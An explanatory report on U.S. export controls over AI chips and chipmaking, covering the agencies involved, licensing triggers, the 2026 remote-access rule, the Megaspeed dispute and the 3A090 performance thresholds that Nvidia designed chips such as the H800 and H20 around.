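# U.S. Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors: The Agencies and the Wassenaar Arrangement

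## What export controls are and why they reach AI chips

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. Congress created the first comprehensive U.S. peacetime system in 1949, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Some of the most contested U.S. controls now cover the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence, and the machines and know-how for making them. The main purpose of these controls is to limit what China can build.

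AI chips are dual-use items, which *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) defines as commodities, software or technologies with both civilian and military applications. The same processor can help a bank spot fraud or help an air force sort satellite images, and an inspector could not tell which from the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the dual-use rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Other governments have their own rules, and 42 states agree on common control lists through a forum called the Wassenaar Arrangement.

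### What counts as an export

The legal meaning of "export" is broader than the everyday one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines four kinds of event, and a single chip can go through several of them over time.

- An export, in the plain case, is a shipment out of the United States. A server maker in Texas sends a rack of AI processors to a customer in Malaysia. Stopovers make no difference: if the crate only passes through Malaysia on its way to Shenzhen, the Texas company has exported to China.
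- A reexport is a shipment of a U.S.-controlled item from one foreign country to another. The Malaysian customer sells the rack on to a buyer in China. American law applies to that sale even if neither party is American.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. The Malaysian customer sells the rack to a Chinese company's subsidiary across town.
- A deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A chip plant in Arizona employs a Chinese engineer on a work visa, and a colleague shows the engineer the controlled recipe for a manufacturing step. The plant has just exported that recipe to China.

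An in-country transfer can happen even if the chips stay where they are. Under a rule that BIS issued in November 2026, a foreign data center changes the end use of its processors when it starts renting large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. That change can itself require a license, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

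A conversation or a glance at a blueprint is enough to count as a deemed export. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide for staff at a national laboratory in California, also lists hands-on training with controlled equipment. The export is treated as going to the country where the foreign person most recently took citizenship or permanent residency. Green-card holders do not count as foreign persons. A large exemption covers published information and the results of fundamental research, so the Arizona engineer can read any chip-design paper in a public journal. The exemption matters a good deal for AI because researchers have published so much of the field's knowledge in open papers.

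### What triggers a license requirement

Almost everything in the United States is "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), but most of it doesn't need a license for every export. Selling an office chair to France, for example, normally requires none. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the end user, and the end use.

Whether an export needs a license depends on both the item and its destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a Commerce Control List that gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN); advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. For most entries, the exporter looks up the reason for control, such as national security, on a chart of countries. An X in the box for the destination country means that the sale needs a license unless an exception applies. AI chips have their own list of destinations.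 Exporters classify their items themselves and, under BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, an honest mistake does not remove the duty to get a license.

Controls on end users and end uses reach further because they can cover items that are not on the Commerce Control List. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom specified exports require a BIS license. A listed company may have trouble buying even ordinary American parts. BIS can also restrict what Americans do. Since October 2022, U.S. citizens and residents have needed a license to support advanced chip production at certain Chinese plants, even if they ship nothing.

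The November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses more than one of these grounds. It adds a destination control that requires a license to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States can avoid this requirement by reporting. The rule also adds an end-use control that applies everywhere and requires a license if the exporter knows that a data center will supply significant computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's group of countries under a U.S. arms embargo, which includes China. For example, a rack bound for Japan ordinarily needs no license, but it does if the exporter knows that a Chinese company will rent it.

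### Neighboring tools

Export controls, tariffs, sanctions and investment screening work differently, but people often group them together. All four can affect the same Chinese chip company.

A tariff is a tax on imports. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, so the United States has restricted them through quantity limits and bans, as Fergusson and colleagues explain. Recent policy has made the distinction between taxes and export restrictions less clear. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 processor to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, examines the uncertain legal basis for charging a fee for permission to export. The administration also acted separately on chip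 imports under Section 232, a statute that lets a president tax imports on national security grounds.

Sanctions, which the Treasury Department runs, usually restrict dealings in general with a country or person, including payments. An Entity List designation is narrower. An American firm may still buy from a listed company or pay it a debt, but needs a license to send that company the specified items.

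Investment screening has two branches. One reviews foreign purchases of American companies, such as a Chinese bid for a U.S. chip designer, and a newer one covers American investment in sensitive Chinese technology. Congress reformed the review of foreign purchases at the same time as it passed ECRA, in both cases because it worried that a rival unable to buy a product could buy the company that makes it.

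### How an AI chip comes to exist

An AI chip begins as a design. Engineers at Nvidia, an American company, work out how to arrange tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, so that the chip can perform huge numbers of multiplications at once. Nvidia's nearest rival among chip sellers is AMD, also American. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Huawei is the leading designer in China. Nobody could place billions of transistors by hand, so designers depend on software that turns a description of the chip's logic into a physical layout and checks it for errors. Three suppliers dominate this software: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the U.S.-based arm of a German group.

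Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends the layout to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates most of the world's advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the closest competitors, and China's most advanced manufacturer, SMIC, is behind all three. Fabrication takes months. Machines build the circuit on a disc of silicon by laying down a thin film, printing a pattern on it, etching away what the pattern leaves exposed, and repeating the process for each layer.

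Lithography, the printing step, is the tightest bottleneck in the supply chain. The machine projects an image of the circuit onto the silicon, and shorter wavelengths of light can print finer detail. The most demanding layers require extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. ASML faces some competition from Nikon and Canon of Japan in older deep-ultraviolet machines. Deposition, etching and inspection equipment comes largely from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

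AI processors need a fast supply of data, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron make nearly all advanced HBM. In packaging, a factory mounts the processor and its memory stacks on a shared base with extremely dense wiring. TSMC also does much of this work, alongside specialists such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States. Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, then build the packages into racks, and data center operators link thousands of racks with fast networks. The largest operators are the American companies Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta.

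This concentration gives Washington its leverage. At several steps, a buyer has only one to three serious suppliers, all in the United States or in countries friendly to it, and a chipmaker that loses access to one step cannot easily make up for it at another. However, the controls leave much of the chain unrestricted. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists what remained open to China in 2025, including some advanced chips under license, computing through third parties, technology for older generations of chips, and open-source research.

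### Why AI takes so many chips

Some rough arithmetic shows the scale. Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, while it processes an enormous amount of text. A standard rule of thumb puts the work at about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, about the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model in 2024:

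6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

A good AI chip of that period could sustain perhaps 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need nearly 2,900 years to complete the training run, while 16,000 chips working together without interruption would need about 65 days. The leading developers have since done larger training runs.

Running the finished model also takes many chips. At two bytes per parameter, the model fills 800 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so holding one copy takes at least six chips, and a company with millions of users needs many copies. Memory speed matters a lot too, because the chips have to read the parameters repeatedly as they generate text.

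The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bases its case for the controls on this need for computing power. In the November 2026 rule, it argues that a foreign actor with enough computing power could train and run models that support military and intelligence work, such as weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Whether scarce chips hold back a rival's AI is a separate and harder question. But chips are easier to control than models because they are physical objects from a handful of factories, while anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy the file.

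### The controls since 2018

- August 13, 2018: President Trump signs ECRA, which has no expiration date, unlike the statutes before it.
- May 2019: BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List.
- October 7, 2022: BIS issues the first broad controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
- October 17, 2023: BIS revises the chip thresholds, catching processors that Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2022 limits.
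- December 2, 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools.
- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- September 30, 2025: BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions to companies that listed parties own by half or more. It suspends the rule in November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027.
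- December 8, 2025: President Trump announces H200 sales to China for a 25% fee, on terms that the law firm Pillsbury says also cover AMD's MI325X.
- January 13, 2026: BIS releases a rule that moves such sales from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026).
- November 19, 2026: The rule on remote access to AI chips takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

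The November rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older rules use "artificial intelligence". The wording follows Executive Order 14434, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump issued on September 29, 2026. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reported that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The order changes official communications and documents but not existing statutes, according to the Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026).

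The new term is easy to misread because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability. In export rules, an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip of the kind that companies already buy by the thousand. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

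## Which U.S. agencies hold which powers

Several agencies share control of American exports. An exporter has to know which one has jurisdiction over a product, because a Commerce license does not authorize exporting one that belongs on the State Department's list.

| Agency | Statute | Rules and lists | What it can forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce: Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) | Export Administration Regulations; Commerce Control List; Entity List | Exports, reexports and in-country transfers of dual-use and some military items; certain help by Americans |
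| State: Directorate of Defense Trade Controls | Arms Export Control Act of 1976 | International Traffic in Arms Regulations; U.S. Munitions List | Exports of weapons, their technical data and related services |
| Treasury: Office of Foreign Assets Control | Chiefly the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | Sanctions programs; list of Specially Designated Nationals | Almost any dealing with a blocked party, including payments and services |
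| Treasury: outbound investment program | The 1977 act, joined in December 2025 by a statute of its own | A rule that lists technologies | American investment in certain Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies |
| Energy | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Rules on assistance to foreign nuclear programs | Transfers of nuclear technology |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | The commission's export licensing rules | Exports of nuclear facilities and material |

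### Dual-use items and weapons

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) requires the commerce secretary to keep a list of controlled items and to list foreign parties and end uses that threaten national security or foreign policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*, the act also covers help that Americans anywhere in the world give to foreign nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or military intelligence services. The Commerce Control List has ten categories, each divided into the same five functional groups, and each entry's code starts with its category number and group letter. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components.

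State's system is stricter and simpler. A defense article is anything that meets a description on the Munitions List or performs equivalently. Nearly all defense articles need a license for nearly every destination, however harmless the buyer, though Canada has a limited exemption. Companies that make them must register with the directorate and pay a yearly fee even if they never export. The administration must notify Congress of large arms sales, usually 30 days ahead, and Congress can pass a law to stop one. ECRA created no comparable step for dual-use goods. State also has a standing policy of refusing arms licenses for China, so Chinese buyers are effectively barred from buying items on the Munitions List.

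An exporter who cannot tell which list applies can ask State for a commodity jurisdiction determination. Jurisdiction over an item can also change. Newsroom America reported, for example, that certain firearm sound suppressors were due to move from State to BIS on November 20, 2026.

### Sanctions, investment and nuclear technology

Treasury imposes sanctions under the president's power to declare a national emergency and then block property and transactions. Once Treasury blocks a company, Americans may not sell to it, pay it or work for it without permission, and banks must freeze any of its assets they hold.

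Treasury's outbound investment program addresses a gap in export controls. An American venture fund can give a Chinese startup introductions, recruits and management advice along with money, and most of that needs no export license. President Biden ordered the program in August 2023, and the rule took effect on January 2, 2025. It covers investment in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

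Treasury's outbound investment rule bans some investments and requires investors to report others within 30 days of closing. The rule has no licensing process. Investors must determine for themselves whether an investment is banned or must be reported, and Treasury can penalize them if they get it wrong.

The U.S. outbound investment rule bars Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use. It also bars investment in companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Americans must report investments in companies training models below those limits but above 10²³ operations. For chips, the rule bans investment in advanced fabrication, chipmaking machines and the design of processors powerful enough to fall under 3A090. Investments in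 most other Chinese chip design and manufacturing must be reported. Publicly traded shares are exempt, as are some passive stakes in investment funds.

Congress wrote the program into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of that year's defense bill. The act extends the program to hypersonic systems, high-performance computing and several more countries, including Russia and Iran, and gives Treasury 450 days to write the new regulations.

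Nuclear controls matter less for AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of reactors and nuclear material, while the Department of Energy authorizes transfers of nuclear know-how. BIS handles power-plant equipment from outside the reactor core, and the State Department handles nuclear items that are part of weapons. The Department of Energy influences AI chip exports mainly by reviewing applications that companies send to BIS.

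### Who reviews and who decides

BIS refers many license applications to the State, Defense and Energy departments. At Defense, the Defense Technology Security Administration, an office under the department's policy chief, handles these referrals. It gathers views from across the military, combines them into one recommendation and defends that recommendation if the departments disagree. It also prepares Defense's position on proposed changes to the Commerce and State regulations, but it does not issue licenses.

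The State Department considers how a sale would affect foreign relations and the spread of weapons. The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so its staff know how a foreign weapons program could use a supercomputer. State, Energy and the Defense Department can each appeal a decision they disagree with.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could communicate better with license reviewers. It recommended that Commerce give reviewers all relevant information and consult them before changing the conditions on a license. Commerce agreed, according to GAO.

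A committee of the same four departments, chaired by Commerce and joined by Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on the Entity List. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one. Commerce therefore cannot formally veto an addition, but the addition has legal force only once BIS publishes it.

That distinction was at issue in a cabinet dispute in November 2026 over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider that the Justice Department is investigating over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Treasury, Defense, State and the U.S. Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. "But Commerce has the pen," he added (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). State, Defense and Treasury would make a majority of a five-member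 committee, but Bessent's account doesn't establish whether the committee ever voted.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) defended Commerce's record in a joint statement three days later. Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024, requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in person that June, before Justice took the lead on the criminal case. This is a fair answer to the charge that Commerce did nothing, but it does not explain why Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List for another 17 months. By November 23 the government had restricted shipments to Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies, according to the International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026).

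### Six test cases

The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, the processors that do most AI work) under 3A090, even if the buyer is a foreign army. The Munitions List classifies items by what they are, so a military buyer does not legally turn a civilian chip into a weapon. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still refuse the license because the buyer is military. If Treasury has blocked the buyer, the seller also needs Treasury's permission.

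Satellites and nuclear weapons need radiation-hardened chips, which keep working under heavy radiation. State controlled the toughest of these until 2014, when a reform moved them to Commerce. A chip rated to survive a total dose of 500,000 rads now falls under 3A001, an entry for electronics. If it also meets four other radiation standards and its maker specially designed it for military or space equipment, it instead falls under 9A515, an entry for spacecraft and their parts. BIS has a policy of refusing licenses to export 9A515 chips to countries under a U.S. arms embargo. State still controls custom chips whose functions the maker designed specifically for a weapon, such as a missile's guidance processor, even if their radiation ratings match those of chips Commerce controls.

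The State Department controls **AI software for weapons targeting**. Its Munitions List covers fire-control and targeting equipment and software directly related to that equipment, even if the software's neural network closely resembles one that sorts personal photos. State also controls "defense services", so an American engineer who trains a foreign army to use the system needs approval even without handing over any code. General-purpose software is harder to classify. The Commerce Department controls an ordinary image-recognition program, but if an American contractor rebuilds it to pick targets, State controls the new version.

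A model's weights are its trained parameters. Once a developer posts them for anyone to download, they fall outside the Commerce regulations because they count as published, as a journal article does. Even the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled only certain unpublished weights. So a Chinese company can download an American open-weight model without anyone needing a license, even if export controls bar it from buying the chips best suited to running the model.

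**Rented cloud computing.** BIS advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent processors in Malaysia that it could not lawfully buy. The November 2026 rule narrows this gap by requiring a license for the chips behind a large rental, but the remote access itself is still not an export. Treasury's sanctions cover services directly, but only for parties Treasury has blocked.

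**A U.S. fund's stake in a Chinese AI company.** Only money crosses the border, so BIS has no role unless the fund also passes on controlled technology. Treasury's thresholds decide the matter. Take DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

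That is above the threshold for reporting but below the threshold for a ban. Based on this model's size alone, an American fund could have bought private shares in DeepSeek in 2025 as long as it told Treasury. The purchase would have been illegal if the model had been as large as Meta's biggest Llama 3, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The program does not cover shares traded on a stock exchange, but a separate Treasury list bars Americans from buying the securities of named Chinese companies. Treasury added SenseTime, a facial-recognition company, to that list in 2021.

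### BIS's money, staff and leaders

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce for industry and security, runs BIS and reports to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, that the bureau's mission is to safeguard "the crown jewels of the American economy".

BIS is a small agency for that job. Its fiscal 2026 budget was $235 million, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). *The Information*, cited by Rogelberg, reported that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China over two years. BIS's annual budget is about 3% of that.

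The bureau's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, GAO found. But in March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million of emergency money, which Senate Democrats put at 10.5% of the bureau's budget, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

The administration has since changed course. For fiscal 2027 it asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS, including 290 more enforcement agents and 38 specialized engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Lutnick told a House subcommittee that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported.

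Most of the planned growth is in enforcement, with much less for the people who write rules and judge licenses. The previous year's request also favored enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) proposed nearly tripling defense-related spending on enforcement from its 2024 level, from $55 million to $158 million. It proposed an 18% rise, to $41 million, for the office that handles licensing. It's hard to know whether this is the right balance, because GAO found that BIS had never assessed what size and mix of staff it needs in the long run.

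### The single agency that never came

President Obama ordered a review of the whole export control system in August 2009. The following April, Robert Gates, then defense secretary, called the system a "byzantine amalgam of authorities, roles, and missions". He wanted one licensing agency, one control list, one body to coordinate enforcement and one computer system. In June 2010 the White House announced plans for an independent agency with cabinet members as its board. It would take over licensing from BIS, State's arms directorate and Treasury's sanctions office. The nuclear agencies would keep their own licensing because they handled so little of it.

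The reformers complained that, as the Congressional Research Service recounts, no agency knew how many licenses the government as a whole had granted or refused. Although BIS consulted other parts of State, it and the arms directorate did not send each other their license applications. An exporter could get approval from one and a refusal from the other for the same destination.

Changing the agencies required an act of Congress. The Obama administration left that step for last and never produced a specific proposal for the new agency. It focused on the control lists, which officials could rewrite by regulation, and that work alone was still unfinished when Obama left office. Officials moved items from 15 Munitions List categories to Commerce, including the radiation-hardened chips. They also created a combined list of restricted parties and got several departments onto a shared computer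 system. When Congress passed ECRA in 2018, it kept the division between the departments.

Merging the licensing agencies into one, with a single control list, would have ended disputes over whether Commerce or State controlled a product. Officials would still have argued over who should get a license, because the new agency would have consulted the same departments.

### Security controls in a trade department

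The case against keeping BIS in Commerce is mostly about conflict of interest. The commerce secretary is supposed to help American companies sell abroad, and export controls block some of those sales. The Reagan administration recognized the problem in 1985, when it separated export licensing from the International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that promotes exports, but both still answer to the same secretary.

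Critics say events in 2026 support their view. Rogelberg, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Lutnick warned White House officials that tighter controls would worsen the trade war with China. Lutnick also reportedly objected to canceling a $7 billion deal for Oracle to lease chips to the Chinese company Tencent. Former Commerce officials allege that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump Says He Has No Plans to Fire Lutnick* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that Lutnick had "done a very good job".

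Some of these accounts come from former employees and bureaucratic rivals, so they deserve less weight. But Bessent sits in the same cabinet, and the government restricted Megaspeed only after he complained on television.

There is a decent case for Commerce as well. Most trade in dual-use goods is civilian, and officials who never talk to chip companies will probably set technical limits badly. A security department also loses little by refusing a sale, so it may refuse too many, and lost sales leave American companies less money for the research that keeps them ahead. ECRA reflects this concern by requiring an assessment of how a proposed export would affect the U.S. defense industrial base, as Fergusson and colleagues note. Abby Warren, Trump's nominee to oversee licensing at BIS, similarly told the Senate Banking Committee in July that controls belong where there are "significant national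 security concerns" but that officials should also consider the economic impact, according to IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026).

However, the argument from expertise depends on BIS's contact with companies, and Powers (2026) finds in *Mind the Gap* that Commerce is now engaging less with industry.

Moving BIS would probably change less than either side hopes. The same bureau in the same department wrote both the sweeping China controls of October 2022 and the looser H200 policy of January 2026. Trump personally announced the H200 sales, and it is hard to imagine any department refusing to carry them out. The White House can also bypass Commerce. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November cloud rule and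 directed BIS to issue it. Commerce's authority to write the rules matters most in decisions too small to hold a president's attention, such as whether to list one cloud company in Singapore.

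## Which chips, tools and AI models are controlled

To require licenses for "advanced AI chips," the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs tests that exporters can apply to actual products. It bases them on things engineers already measure, such as how many operations a chip performs per second or how narrow a hole a machine can etch. What BIS measures has mattered more than where it sets the threshold, because chip designers are free to change anything it doesn't measure.

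### Reading a control list entry

The letter in a code such as 3A090 can also be B for machines that make or test items, C for materials, D for software or E for technology, meaning the know-how to develop or produce an item. In the electronics category, for example, 3B001 covers chipmaking machines, and 3E001 covers know-how for chips and the machines that make them. The first digit after the letter usually shows the type of control. A 0 marks national security items that other governments normally control too, and a 9 marks items that the United States mostly controls alone.

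By that convention, the AI chip entry should be 3A990, because the United States adopted it alone. A public commenter pointed this out. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the 0 was appropriate because it would submit the new items to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

3A090 has three paragraphs. Paragraph .a covers the most powerful AI chips, .b covers a less powerful band, and .c covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The type of processor doesn't matter, so Google's custom AI chips count in the same way as Nvidia's graphics processors.

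A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers, circuit boards and components that contain chips reaching the 3A090.a or .b limits. Without it, an exporter could mount a controlled chip in a server and ship the server under a less restrictive entry. Some servers fall under other entries, for instance because they encrypt data, so in 2023 BIS added a .z paragraph to nine of those entries. An encryption product that also reaches the AI chip limits now falls under 5A002.z.

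### The arithmetic of an AI chip

Most of the work in an AI model consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The regulatory measure of a chip's computing power, total processing performance (TPP), counts how many of these steps the chip can do:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so an exporter can take the operations per second from the datasheet and multiply by the bit length. Multiplying by bit length puts chips on a common scale, since a processor can often do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the example of a chip that reaches a TPP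 of 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Exporters must also ignore the extra speed that some chips get by skipping zeros in the data. Nvidia's datasheets often give the figure that includes this extra speed, which is twice as high.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. Only silicon with modern, three-dimensional transistors counts, so a designer can't lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon made with an older process.

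A chip falls under 3A090.a if it has either of the following:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92

Paragraph .b covers chips that miss those limits but have either of the following:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

The scores below use the manufacturers' published speeds. The B300's silicon area is approximate, and Huawei has not published the Ascend 950's silicon area.

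| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) × bits | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Performance density | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H200 (2024) | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H20 (2024) | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | None |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 15,000 × 4 | 60,000 | about 1,600 | about 37 | 3A090.a |
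| Huawei Ascend 950 (2026) | 1,000 × 8 | 8,000 | not published | not known | 3A090.a |

The A100 slightly exceeds both the TPP and density limits, which suggests that BIS set them with that chip in mind. The density limit is meant to stop buyers from replacing a few large chips with many small ones. If a designer cut the A100 into thirds, each piece would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but three of them would do the same work. Each would still have a density of 6.0, so 3A090.a would cover it.

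TPP overstates how much better the B300 is at training. The chip's score of 60,000 comes from 4-bit operations, which mainly help with running finished models. At 16 bits, it would score about 40,000. Both scores are far above the limit, so the chip is controlled either way.

Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt from both paragraphs if their TPP is below 4,800, which keeps ordinary gaming hardware out of the licensing system. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300, so the company made a version for China, the 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

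A foundry such as TSMC makes chips from a customer's layout and can't always tell how powerful they are, so a customer might understate a chip's power. To address this, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued a due-diligence rule in January 2025 that requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for a data center. An approved designer can rebut the presumption by attesting to the chip's scores. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company can show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Phone processors are typically below that limit, but an H100 has 80 billion. The November 2026 rule removed some of these options for designers in countries that need a license for AI chips.

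### From the A800 to the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first version of the test, which used different criteria. The rule was meant to limit China's access to advanced computing for nuclear weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance. The original 3A090 covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips.

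The second condition covered connection speed because training a large model means splitting the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly swap results, and slow connections leave them waiting. But Nvidia easily avoided the controls by slowing the connections on two chips without reducing their computing power for AI work. It cut the A100's connection speed from 600 gigabytes a second to 400 and sold the chip in China as the A800. It also slowed the H100's connections, which ran at 900 gigabytes a second, and sold that chip there as the H800.

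Engineers can partly make up for slow connections by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. In October 2023, BIS acknowledged that other chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the ones it had restricted. It replaced the connection speed test with the present limits on TPP and density, which brought both the A800 and the H800 under 3A090.a.

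The 2023 rule also created an intermediate level of control for weaker chips. An exporter could notify BIS before shipping data center chips in 3A090.b, or gaming chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, to China. BIS and other agencies then had 25 days to object.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below even the lower band. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is under 3.2. This time compliance greatly reduced performance, and the H20 delivers only 15% of the H100's computing power from the same large piece of silicon. The density rule helps explain this apparently wasteful design, because the same computing power on a much smaller piece of silicon would have put the H20 in 3A090.b.

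However, the test did not measure how fast a processor could read its own memory. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. Memory speed matters especially for generating text, so the H20 was good for running finished models, though poor for training. BIS closed this gap in April 2025 without changing the entry. The government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. By Nvidia's account, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speed.

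In January 2026, BIS used memory speed in a published rule, this time to loosen controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) made chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory speed under 6,500 gigabytes a second eligible for case-by-case review if the exporter meets certain conditions. Examples include the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set this limit to fit a particular product too. These chips still need a license because the limits in 3A090 have not changed.

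### High-bandwidth memory

A country that can't buy AI chips can try to make them, but each chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 3A090.c to control HBM that hasn't yet been attached to a processor. Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM, according to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

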